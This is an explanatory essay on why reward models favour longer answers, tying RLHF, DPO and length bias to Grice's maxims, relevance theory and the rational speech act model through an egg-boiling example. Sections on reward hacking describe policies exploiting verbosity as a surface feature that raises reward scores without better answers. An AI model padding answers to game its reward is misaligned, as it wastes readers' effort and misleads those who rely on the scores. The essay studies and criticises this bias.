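# Why reward models favour longer answers, and what pragmatics says about it

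## Reward models, preference pairs and length bias

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which developers treat as a measure of the answer's quality. To train the language model behind a chatbot, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that it produces the kinds of answer that score well more often. Reward models often score longer answers higher than their content deserves, a tendency researchers call length bias, so the language models learn to write more. Pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, had theories about how much a speaker should say long before chatbots existed.

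Suppose someone standing at a stove asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. A short answer would be "Six minutes, starting from boiling water." A padded one might be, "Great question! Boiling an egg is a simple skill, but timing matters. For a soft yolk, boil the egg for six minutes, starting from boiling water. Six minutes leaves the yolk soft, while a much longer time makes it firm. Everyone's taste is different, so feel free to experiment. Enjoy your egg!"

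A reward model should surely score the short answer higher for this reader. Both answers contain the same instruction, but in the padded one the cook has to read a compliment and a remark about timing before reaching it. But a reward model's scores come from the comparisons in its training data. If the people who compared answers like these tended to pick the fuller one, the padded answer will probably score higher.

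### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the language model (the *policy*) to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) gives a textbook account of it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

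Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label that records which was preferred. In the simplest setup, a paid labeler chats with a model, sees two candidate replies and picks one. An early Anthropic interface offered eight grades of preference, but the reward model's training used only which reply was preferred. Labels can also come from other sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets. One held human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, and another ranked StackExchange answers by their upvotes. In the third, a language model wrote both answers, with prompts that steered one of them towards being unhelpful. In most of the popular open datasets now, a strong model judges the answers, though Lambert reports that the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

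These labels record only which of two answers the labeler preferred, so the winner may be a poor answer or even an incorrect one. They also don't record the reason for the choice. A labeler might pick the padded egg answer because it seemed friendly, because it looked thorough at a glance, or because the short one seemed curt, and the label would be the same in each case.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. To connect that number to the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model gives the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 as

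$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Suppose the padded egg answer scores 1.4 and the short one 1.0. With a gap of 0.4, the formula gives the padded answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler chose. If the labeler chose the padded answer, the loss is 0.51, and the update widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose the short answer, the loss is 0.91, and the update narrows the gap by about 1.5 times as much. So if labelers choose padded answers over short ones like these six times in ten, the updates cancel on average and the gap settles at about 0.4.

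The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.4 and 101.0 give the same prediction as any other pair 0.4 apart, so a single score means nothing on its own. The formula also has no term for quality. Any property of the text that helps predict winners can raise the score, and length is very easy for a neural network to pick up.

### What developers do with the score

The standard use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. With nothing to hold it back, a policy can drift into repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

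$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers, and $\beta$ the price of that difference. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

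The optimal policy multiplies the probability that the starting model gave an answer by an exponential of the answer's score, which can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. With $\beta = 0.1$, the egg answers' gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the short one by $e^{4}$, about 55. With 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, the factor is about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum and reward models differ in scale, so these are not forecasts. Still, a six-in-ten preference among labelers can become close to a rule in the policy. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it depends on how far the policy moves from the starting model, not on how long the answers are. If the starting model already gave padded answers a fairly high probability, the policy can favour them with only a small penalty.

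Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model's score without changing the policy. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If one answer in sixteen is padded and the reward model gives padding a higher score, the user gets the padded answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards, so developers can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. The reward is still there implicitly, as a measure of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. If the pairs favour longer answers, the policy picks up that bias directly, and developers have no separate reward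 model to inspect for it.

All three methods optimize a stand-in for what people want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how policies exploit such stand-ins, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put verbosity in their most basic category, the exploitation of surface features, which are traits that correlate with high scores without causing success at the task. They explain that policies drift this way mostly because producing forty more words is much easier than reasoning better.

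### Length, informativeness and verbosity

Complaints about long answers tend to run together three things that come apart quite easily.

An answer's length is the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it contains. The egg answers are 6 and 52 words long, and a program can count those words without interpreting them.

An answer is informative to the extent that it narrows down the possibilities its reader is unsure about. If the cook initially thinks any whole number of minutes from three to ten might be right, both answers cut eight possibilities to one, so they are equally informative despite the difference of 46 words. Adding "Allow a little longer high in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature" to the short answer would give a cook in La Paz information they need, but would be of no use to one in Rotterdam.

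Verbosity means words that take effort to read but are of no use to the reader. So the mountain sentence is verbose for a reader in Rotterdam but not for one in La Paz. A two-thousand-word tutorial can be free of verbosity if the reader asked for a tutorial. A short answer can also be too vague, and "A few minutes" is much worse than "Six minutes, starting from boiling water". The philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation cover both failures, since they require speakers to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more.

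*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) draws a similar distinction. It divides the quality that a judge perceives into "desirability", which includes consistency and freedom from toxicity and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which is the amount of information in an answer and tends to grow with length. The split is useful, but information mass is a conditional entropy, roughly a measure of how much unpredictable content the answer holds given the prompt, so it differs from informativeness in the sense above. Three true and surprising facts about hens would increase it without helping the cook get a soft yolk.

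### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

A correlation between reward score and answer length is not enough to establish length bias. An early paper, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), found a strong correlation in 4,000 outputs and treated it as the bias, on the ground that length alone should not determine how helpful or harmless an answer is. That premise is true, but longer answers often contain the extra step or worked example that the reader wanted, and where they do, even a perfect reward model would score them higher on average. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, because it may correspond to greater informativeness.

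This makes a correlation between length and reward hard to interpret on its own. *One Bias After Another* (2026), for instance, reports rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37 in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. Some bias may have survived the training, or the longer answers in the test set may have been better.

We want to know the causal effect of an attribute $W$ on an answer's reward, which *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from a naive comparison. The naive comparison is the average reward of answers that have $W$ minus the average reward of answers that lack it. The causal effect is the average change in reward when the same answer gains $W$ and everything else about it stays fixed. In the paper's sentiment example, if the negative answers in a dataset also have more typos, the naive comparison mixes the effect of typos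 into the effect of sentiment, and it can show a large effect even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

Length is an awkward attribute for this treatment, because nobody can add forty words to a text and leave the rest of it unchanged. The words have to be some words or other. What an experimenter can try to hold fixed is what the reader gets out of the answer, and this gives length bias a usable definition: a tendency to score an answer higher for being longer, beyond what its content justifies. A reward model that regularly prefers padded answers like the one about the egg has a length bias. One that prefers "Six minutes, starting from boiling water" to "A few minutes" does not, although it too has picked the longer answer. (Some readers may enjoy the compliment in the padded version. Fair enough; delete it and the point stands.)

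Preference pairs cannot, in general, settle which kind of preference a reward model has learned. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the true reward, on average, does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features under study are fixed, and structurally relevant otherwise. They point out that their test may class length as relevant because length can carry the influence of several other things at once. They also stress that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, and that collecting more of it does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose every longer answer in a training set also contained one more useful fact. A reward for facts and a reward for words would fit those labels equally well. The two rewards would give different results only when a policy began to write long answers without the extra facts,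 and by then one of them would already be guiding the training.

### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Reinforcement learning lengthens this text too, but the case is different because reasoning that stays hidden takes computation, not a reader's effort. Longer reasoning can also improve accuracy, up to a point. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models on mathematics and code under various length controls and often found the best accuracy at a middling length. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, one model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens of output, against 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens when its length was not controlled. The reward in those runs came from checking final answers, not from preferences between texts, so a theory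 of conversation adds little to the explanation.

### Two questions

For text that people do read, we need to explain why the bias arises and what a better reward would look like. The bias could come from the people who compare answers, from the way reward models generalise from their choices, or from the optimization that follows, and each would need a different fix. A common remedy is a length penalty, which lowers the reward as an answer grows, whatever the prompt or content. It would penalise the sentence about mountains equally for a reader in La Paz and a reader in Rotterdam. Pragmatics suggests scoring an answer by what it does for a particular reader, minus that reader's effort. That sounds closer to what the cook wants, but it requires some estimate of who is asking and why, which a length penalty does not.

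## Grice and relevance theory on how much to say

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, set out to explain how people mean more than they say. Most later theories of how much a speaker should say start from this paper, which comes from lectures he gave at Harvard in 1967. In one example, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Nobody has called the friend dishonest, but the listener will probably gather that he might be tempted. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an *implicature*, and he thought that listeners work implicatures out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them.

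### The cooperative principle and the maxims

Grice treats conversation as something people do together for a purpose. The purpose can be definite, such as settling a question, or loose, as in casual chat, but at any stage it makes some remarks unsuitable. Under his *cooperative principle*, speakers should make each contribution "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs" by the purpose or direction the participants accept.

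Grice then listed more specific rules, the *maxims*, in four categories whose names echo Kant. Under Quality, speakers shouldn't say what they believe to be false or what they lack evidence for. Relation has one maxim, "Be relevant". Manner is about how speakers put things, and its maxims are to avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief and be orderly. Quantity is about how much information to give, and its two maxims are "Make your contribution as informative as is required ..." and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required."

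The phrase in brackets means that how much an answer should say depends on what the answer is for. A cook at the stove who asks how long to boil an egg needs a number of minutes. A food-science student who types the same question might need the temperatures at which the white and the yolk set, so "Six minutes" would not be enough. Grice compares this to mending a car, where the number of screws a helper should hand over depends on the stage of the repair. A mechanic who needs four expects four, not two or six.

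Speakers often have to guess at the purpose. Grice compared information to money, since people often give both without knowing how the recipient will use them. He thought there was a presumption in favour of including a detail if it would probably let the hearer answer a considerable variety of further questions. So a speaker may need to say more than the question literally asks for. For example, the cook didn't ask whether to start from cold or boiling water, but six minutes from each would produce quite different eggs.

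"Be brief" belongs under Manner because it concerns the wording, not the information. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that Miss X produced "a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of "Home Sweet Home" instead of saying that she sang it. Readers conclude the singing was dreadful. Grice spells the maxim out as "avoid unnecessary prolixity". The linguist Laurence Horn, in *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, reprints it with a "sic" after "unnecessary", presumably because prolixity is unnecessary by definition.

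An over-long answer can therefore have two faults that Grice distinguished. It can contain facts the reader has no use for, or state useful facts in too many words.

### Grice's doubt about saying too much

Grice called the maxim against giving too much information disputable right after stating it. One might object that a speaker who says too much is still cooperating and has only wasted some time. Grice replied that the extra information may raise side issues, and may mislead hearers who assume the speaker had some point in providing it. But he also suspected that the maxim might be redundant, because the maxim "Be relevant" may already forbid the same excess.

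Grice returned to this with an example of an over-informative speaker. Suppose a customer phones a shop to ask whether it is open, and the person who answers says yes, adds that this is certain, and lists the evidence. If the caller thinks he is just being talkative, she may wonder whether he is as sure as he claims. If she thinks he is doing it on purpose, his answer suggests that there is some room for dispute. Grice thought the maxim of Relation could arguably explain this suggestion without a maxim against saying too much, presumably because the caller looks for the relevance of the evidence and finds it in the possibility of doubt.

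If Grice was right, saying too little and saying too much are different kinds of fault, although his example of the screws suggests a single scale with the right number in the middle. An answer says too little when it leaves out something the listener needs. A cook who hears "a few minutes" still lacks a precise time, and improving the rest of the answer won't supply it. An answer says too much when it includes particular items that don't belong, and a critic has to identify them one by one. Grice illustrates the first fault with a helper who hands over too few screws during a car repair, and irrelevance with one who offers a good book to someone mixing a cake. A single answer can have both faults, like a two-hundred-word reply on the history of egg-boiling that never gives a time. No word count can therefore separate good answers from bad ones, because cutting a reply in half might remove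 either irrelevant history or the time the cook needs.

Whether Relation covers every case of excess depends on what "relevant" means. In an example from a Hong Kong Polytechnic University teaching page, a speaker says "It's three o'clock" when the time is 2:58 and 37 seconds, because three o'clock is close enough for normal conversation. The exact time would be relevant to the topic but not to the purpose of the conversation, unless someone needed that precision, for example to launch a rocket. For Relation to rule out the extra detail, Grice needs "relevant" to mean relevant to the purpose. He admitted that his one-line maxim hid questions about kinds of relevance that he found "exceedingly difficult".

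### Horn and Levinson: two opposed pressures

Later theorists mostly wanted fewer rules. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, counts two principles in Horn's theory, three in the linguist Stephen Levinson's, and one in relevance theory.

Horn treated Quality as a precondition for saying anything useful and reduced the other maxims to two principles. Under the Q principle, speakers should make their contribution sufficient and say as much as they can. Under the R principle, they should make it necessary and say no more than they must. Q covers Grice's maxim of giving enough information and his maxims against obscurity and ambiguity. R covers Relation, brevity, order and the disputed maxim against giving too much information. Horn shares Grice's doubt about that last maxim, asking what could make a contribution too informative except material that isn't strictly relevant at that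 stage of the exchange.

The model goes back to the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who in 1949 described two opposing economies in language. The speaker's economy favours a vocabulary of one word, which would leave hearers to guess the meaning, while the hearer's economy favours a separate word for every meaning. Real languages settle somewhere in between, and familiar things get short names, as when *moving pictures* became *movies*.

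The two principles also lead hearers to opposite kinds of conclusion. If someone says that some of the guests have left, a hearer relying on Q will conclude that not all of them have, since the speaker should otherwise have said "all". A hearer relying on R reads more into a short phrase than its literal meaning. "My brother went to jail" suggests that he is a prisoner, while "My brother went to the jail" suggests only that he travelled there. Horn takes this to be a general pattern, in which the short form describes the stereotypical situation and the longer one describes the remaining situations. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests something less direct than a shooting, because the speaker could have said "killed" but didn't.

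*Minimization and conversational inference* (Levinson, 1987) examines the apparent paradox that, under certain conditions, the less people say, the more they mean. A review on LINGUIST List of Levinson's later book describes two of the rules of thumb he used to explain how people infer what is left unsaid: "what isn't said, isn't" and "what is simply described is stereotypically exemplified". People who hear that there is a blue pyramid on the red cube conclude that the cube has no cone on it and that the pyramid is touching the cube. Similarly, the short egg answer doesn't mention a hen, a pan or a stove because the cook will assume them, and a writer who specified all three would make the cook wonder why.

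Levinson separated the amount of information from the amount of wording, which Horn had treated together. "Some" is less informative than "all", whereas "caused to die" is mainly longer than "killed". Levinson gave the inferences from wordy phrases their own label because they depend on manner. Horn kept his two principles but conceded that whether one mechanism is at work is a real question. The separation is useful for studying length because it matches Grice's distinction between how much is conveyed and how many words are used.

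### Relevance theory

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson dropped Grice's maxims and built a theory on relevance, which Grice had left undefined. Their definition of relevance applies to anything a mind can process, including sentences, sights, smells and memories.

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber call an input relevant to a person when it combines with what that person already has in mind to produce a *positive cognitive effect*, a worthwhile difference to how the person represents the world. Suppose a commuter sees her train pull in, looks at her watch, remembers the timetable and concludes that the train is late. She couldn't have reached that conclusion from the sight of the train or the timetable alone. The sight could also have other cognitive effects, such as strengthening her impression that the service is getting worse or making her abandon a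 plan to shop on the way to work. False conclusions don't count as positive effects.

Relevance comes in degrees. If the train is half an hour late, the commuter may have to reorganise the day, while a one-minute delay changes very little. Reaching any conclusion also takes *processing effort*, including perception, memory and inference. Other things being equal, an input is more relevant the greater its positive effects and the less effort it takes.

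Wilson and Sperber illustrate this with Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She rings her host to ask what is on the menu, and the host could truthfully give any of three replies:

- "We are serving meat."
- "We are serving chicken."
- "Either we are serving chicken or (7² − 3) is not 46."

All three are relevant to Mary, but "We are serving chicken" is the most relevant. It has more effects than the reply about meat, because everything that follows from the meat also follows from the chicken, and Mary also learns that dinner could make her ill. It takes less effort than the reply with the arithmetic. Seven squared minus 3 is 46, so the second half of that reply is false and the first half must be true. Mary gets the same information, but only after doing a sum. The reply about meat conveys the least information and the one with the arithmetic uses the most words, and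 the theory gives a different reason why each is worse, without using a maxim of Quantity.

Padding looks more like an example from *Relevance* (Sperber and Wilson, 1986), the book that launched the theory. A listener knows that Susan has thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, and that couples who both have it should be warned about having children. The listener then hears that Susan is marrying Bill, who also has thalassemia, which is highly relevant. If the speaker adds that 1967 was a great year for French wines, the listener can draw no further conclusions from it but still has to process the words, so the longer statement is less relevant than the shorter one. Sperber and Wilson don't count the effort of recording a worthwhile conclusion once the listener has reached it, because they argue that thinking might otherwise never be worth the effort.

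Two principles connect this definition to conversation. One is the *cognitive principle*, that human minds tend to maximise relevance, because evolution has favoured efficient use of attention. In a later chapter, also titled *Relevance Theory*, Wilson (2016) responds to the complaint that this principle is unfalsifiable by giving examples of what would falsify it, such as evidence that people systematically attend to informative but irrelevant inputs. Wilson also cites an experiment in which Van der Henst, Sperber and Politzer told people that A is taller than B and C is taller than B, and asked what follows. Infinitely many conclusions follow, but 43% of participants answered that nothing does, apparently because none of the conclusions was worth knowing.

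According to the *communicative principle*, every act of overt communication conveys a presumption of its own optimal relevance. A speaker needs the hearer's attention, and attention goes to what seems relevant, so by speaking at all she suggests that listening will be worth it. The presumption has two clauses:

- (a) The utterance is at least relevant enough to be worth the hearer's effort in processing it.
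- (b) It is the most relevant one compatible with the speaker's abilities and preferences.

Clause (a) sets a minimum that varies with the circumstances. Friends in a pub after work expect little and put in little effort, whereas people at a seminar expect much more. Clause (b) entitles the hearer to something better than the minimum, within what the speaker is able and willing to provide. In the 1986 version, this clause covered only how the speaker worded a message she had already chosen, but the later version also covers the choice of message. In Wilson and Sperber's example, a speaker who wants to convey that she has started writing her paper does better to say "I've already written a third of the paper", because the hearer can conclude more from the extra detail. The theory can therefore favour a fuller answer as readily as a shorter one.

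### The padded egg answer again

The accounts agree that the padded answer about the egg is too long, though for rather different reasons.

Grice's maxims apply differently to each extra part of the egg answer. "Six minutes leaves the yolk soft" repeats the instruction, so it adds no information and the disputed maxim against giving too much information can't apply. It violates Manner instead. The remark that a much longer time makes the yolk firm does add information, which the cook didn't ask for, so it comes under Relation or the disputed maxim. "Great question!" is harder to place. Grice accepted that people normally follow a rule of politeness, but he left it off his list because he had designed the list for exchanging information. He called that purpose too narrow and wanted to generalise the scheme, at least to include influencing what other people do. Someone defending the compliment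 could start from that broader scheme, but would have to defend it as good manners, not as help with the egg.

Horn's R principle can account for nearly all of the surplus, since the writer said more than the cook needed. The padding is also surplus under relevance theory, because this cook spends effort reading it and gets no positive cognitive effect. But a nervous beginner who reads that boiling an egg is a simple skill may correctly conclude that there is little to worry about, which would be a positive cognitive effect. Grice's theory allows for such differences between readers only through the purpose of the exchange, whereas relevance theorists also consider everything else the reader has in mind, including doubts and plans that the writer knows nothing about.

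### Where the accounts disagree

The sharpest dispute is about cooperation. Sperber and Wilson argue that a speaker and a hearer need to share only the aim that the hearer should recognise what the speaker is trying to convey. If a dinner guest asks what the house cost and the host pointedly says nothing, the silence could convey that he doesn't know or that he would rather not say. Grice's theory allows only the first implicature, because keeping quiet for lack of evidence is compatible with cooperation, while refusing to answer breaks the principle on which every implicature depends. Grice did describe speakers who opt out by saying that their lips are sealed, but on his theory they can't *implicate* their refusal. People do this all the time, so the objection seems right. Wilson reports that Grice later responded that people in hostile exchanges still honour the principle to the extent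 of "aping its application". She replies that it is no longer obvious what the principle adds after such a large concession.

Grice's version is more useful for judging answers because it sets a standard. A speaker who shares the hearer's purpose ought to supply what that purpose requires. Sperber and Wilson agree that people who hold back answers may be to blame, "but not for violating principles of communication". They add that speakers can communicate without knowing the principle of relevance, just as parents can have children without knowing genetics. Even a bore conveys the presumption of relevance, though it is false. So relevance theory describes what hearers presume, and it becomes advice only if someone adds that speakers should make the presumption true. Wilson notes that helpful speakers may aim for maximal relevance, which is more than hearers are entitled to expect.

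The accounts also differ over whose effort brevity saves. Horn, following Zipf, says it saves the speaker's. An abbreviation such as "PC" is easier to say, but the hearer has to decide whether it means a computer, political correctness or Providence College. Relevance theory counts the hearer's effort directly. The speaker's effort matters only as a limit on what she is willing and able to do, since few people will draw a map when a sentence of directions is enough. The same sentence often saves effort for both, but a text that is too compressed makes the hearer work harder, and Horn quotes Horace's complaint that he strives to be brief and becomes obscure.

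The training objective described earlier contains a reward and a KL penalty, and neither includes a term for the effort of writing. A chatbot therefore has no equivalent of the laziness that keeps human speakers brief, so any pressure towards brevity has to come from the reader's side.

The theorists agree more about surplus material, since all of them expect the hearer to look for a reason behind it. Horn holds that a speaker who chooses a longer form always has a sufficient reason, though not always the same one. For example, a woman who wrote to an advice column about "the mother of my grandchildren" meant her ex-daughter-in-law. Sperber and Wilson require surplus information to be relevant in its own right. In their example, Peter asks Mary whether she would drive a Mercedes, and she answers that she wouldn't drive an expensive car. Peter has to work out the "no", which takes more effort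 than hearing it, so he is entitled to look for further conclusions. He might conclude that she would refuse a Rolls-Royce as well, or that she disapproves of displays of wealth. Mary needn't have had any particular one of these conclusions in mind, but she must have expected some of them to make the extra effort worthwhile.

If hearers reason like this, padding can mislead as well as waste time. A cook who reads "feel free to experiment" may suspect that six minutes isn't reliable. Sperber and Wilson think that hearers who find no point in the extra words usually conclude that the speaker tried to be relevant and failed. In rare cases, such as a filibuster, they conclude that the speaker isn't really addressing them. People who read chatbot answers every day may have learned to skip the compliment without concluding anything from it, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

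All of these theories explain implicatures after the fact better than they predict them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists the standard objections, including that the principles clash, that they fail to pick out one interpretation, and that speakers often have other goals. For example, "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do, but as a reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it suggests that the speaker doesn't know. A rule to say as much as one can fits both readings equally well. This objection weakens any precise prediction of what a reader will infer from an extra sentence, but it does much less to weaken the simpler claim that the sentence takes effort to read and should be worth that effort.

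### More or less relevant, but by how much?

Wilson and Sperber write that relevance is comparative rather than quantitative, so it "allows clear comparisons in some cases, but not in all". They do not give developers a formula for calculating a relevance score by subtracting effort from effects.

Sperber and Wilson compare relevance to flexibility. An object is more flexible the more easily it bends, and also the further it bends. If one rod bends easily but only a little, and another bends a long way but only under great force, we can't say which is more flexible. Relevance works the same way. If two answers take similar effort, the one with more effects is more relevant, and if they have similar effects, the one that takes less effort is more relevant. The short egg answer is therefore more relevant than the padded one. But suppose the longer answer instead added a sentence about high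 altitudes, and the cook lived halfway up a mountain. That answer would have somewhat more effect and take somewhat more effort, so the definition wouldn't rank the two.

Sperber and Wilson give several reasons for stopping there. Some ingredients of relevance can be counted, such as the number of conclusions an input yields, but others can't, such as the strength of a conclusion or the level of attention. Time is a poor measure of effort, since a minute of hard concentration takes more effort than a minute of daydreaming. Counting each mental step would add another step, which defeats the purpose of saving effort. And if people did keep such totals, they could compare any two pieces of information, however unrelated. Sperber and Wilson offer a sentence about planting bulbs for a colourful garden and another about swimming in chlorinated water, and ask what procedure could compare the effort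 that each takes. Finally, the rate at which effort trades against effect varies between people, and with how alert a person is.

These arguments concern human psychology and don't rule out a numerical measure of relevance. Sperber and Wilson say that one could define relevance quantitatively for an automaton by counting the conclusions it draws and the operations it performs. Somebody would then have to decide, "in a principled or arbitrary way", how to weigh the two. Researchers make that choice when they set a penalty on words in formal models of conversation.

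Preference pairs also produce numbers, but by forcing a choice. A labeler who doesn't know where the cook lives must still pick between the short egg answer and the one with the sentence about altitude, even though relevance theory may not rank either above the other. Something other than relevance, quite possibly length, may then decide the choice.

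## Formal models that weigh information against effort

Most formal models that calculate how much a speaker should say start from the *rational speech act model*, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. It is a probabilistic model of a speaker who weighs what a listener will learn against the effort of producing the words. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a small game. The speaker wants the listener to pick out one of three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square) and can use only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

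### The rational speech act model

The model begins with a *literal listener*, who knows what words mean but never asks why somebody chose them. On hearing an utterance $u$, this listener rules out every state of the world $s$ in which $u$ is false:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \;\propto\; P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is how likely the listener thought $s$ was beforehand, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if false. If the three objects start out equally likely, "blue" leaves the blue square and the blue circle with probability 0.5 each, while "circle" leaves only the blue circle.

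The speaker then gives each utterance a utility, which is the log probability of the intended meaning minus the cost $C(u)$ of the words:

$$U(u;s) = \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u).$$

The logarithm is 0 if the listener becomes certain of the right state, and negative otherwise. For a speaker who means the blue circle, "circle" scores 0 and "blue" scores $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69, before any penalty for effort. "Green" scores minus infinity, because the literal listener would rule out the blue circle, which is not green.

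Finally, the speaker picks an utterance by a *softmax* rule, which makes better utterances likelier without always choosing the best one:

$$P_S(u \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\,\alpha\,U(u;s)}.$$

With equal costs and $\alpha = 1$, the speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. As $\alpha$ grows, the speaker gets closer to always choosing the best option.

A *pragmatic listener* can infer what this speaker meant from the word they chose. Someone who meant the blue circle would probably have said "circle", so "blue" more likely refers to the blue square. Bayes' rule gives the square a probability of 0.6. The model thus quantifies the kind of inference that Horn's Q principle describes, as when "some" suggests "not all".

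The softmax rule has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies a starting probability by the exponential of a score. In the softmax rule, the starting probabilities are all equal and $\alpha$ takes the place of $1/\beta$. This idealised speaker therefore differs from an optimally trained chatbot mostly in what goes into the score.

### Which terms correspond to Grice's maxims

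If all states start out equally likely, the speaker's rule splits into three factors:

$$P_S(u \mid s) \;\propto\; [\![u]\!](s) \;\times\; \left(\frac{1}{\text{number of states where } u \text{ is true}}\right)^{\alpha} \times\; \left(e^{-C(u)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Scontras and colleagues match the speaker's behaviour to three of Grice's maxims: the speaker avoids falsehoods (Quality), prefers utterances that rule out more states (Quantity), and prefers utterances that take less effort (Manner). Raising $\alpha$ sharpens both preferences but does not change the ban on falsehood, which fits the special status Grice gave Quality.

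However, the Quantity factor covers only Grice's demand for enough information. There is no separate factor for his disputed maxim against giving too much, or for the maxim of Relation.

The egg answers show how the factors interact. Suppose the cook thinks any whole number of minutes from three to ten is equally likely, "a few minutes" is true of three to six, and each word lowers an answer's utility by 0.05. The table gives the utility of three answers and how often the speaker would choose each when $\alpha = 1$.

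| Answer | Words | Log probability of "six" | Cost | Utility | Chosen | Chosen if words were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A few minutes" | 3 | −1.39 | 0.15 | −1.54 | 21% | 11% |
| The short answer | 6 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 72% | 44% |
| The padded answer | 52 | 0 | 2.60 | −2.60 | 7% | 44% |

If there is no penalty for using more words, the speaker is as likely to give the padded answer as the short one, since both leave the cook certain of the time. Adding the penalty makes the short answer ten times as likely as the padded one.

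### Why informativeness gives no reason to stop

Adding a true statement to an answer can rule out false states but not the true one, so the literal listener's probability for the truth rises or stays the same. A speaker who cared only about informativeness would therefore lose nothing by continuing, and would gain whenever the next sentence contained a new fact.

The effort term changes this, because the speaker now includes a sentence only if it adds enough information to justify its length. The speaker drops the compliment in the padded egg answer because it adds no information, and drops repetition for the same reason.

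But this test doesn't account for whether anyone wants the information. Suppose the model also includes whether the egg came from a brown hen or a white one, and the cook doesn't know which. There are now sixteen states, and "six minutes" leaves two of them. Adding "and the egg came from a brown hen" incurs a penalty of 0.40 for eight words and raises the log probability by 0.69, so the speaker adds it. A higher penalty per word would exclude this remark, but it would also exclude an equally long and equally informative one about altitude, which the cook in La Paz needs.

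Pragmatics doesn't settle the form of the cost either. Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, use the logarithm of the utterance's length. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the length halves an utterance's chance of being chosen, other things being equal. The second word adds 0.69 to the cost and the fifty-first only 0.02, whereas a linear cost adds the same amount for every word. A logarithmic cost therefore does little to discourage one more paragraph at the end of a long answer.

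One fix is to score the speaker only on how much she tells the listener about the *question under discussion*, the question that a stretch of conversation is meant to answer. Scontras and colleagues describe versions of the model that group together all states with the same answer to that question. They use this to explain exaggeration. A speaker who says that a coffee cost a million dollars may be answering a question about how she feels, not about the price. If the cook's question is how long to boil the egg, brown and white hens fall into the same group, so mentioning the hen's colour adds nothing to the speaker's score.

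This works for the hen but goes wrong when useful information lies outside the question. If a customer asks a barista "Do you have iced tea?" and there is none, "No" answers the question completely, but most of us would still hope to hear that there is iced coffee.

### Valuing information by the decision it improves

Robert van Rooij (then spelled van Rooy) proposed that people ask questions because they face a choice, called a *decision problem*. In *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems*, van Rooy (2003) uses statistical decision theory to measure how relevant an answer is. In *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, he argues that the asker's decision problem also determines whether a question calls for every correct item or only some of them.

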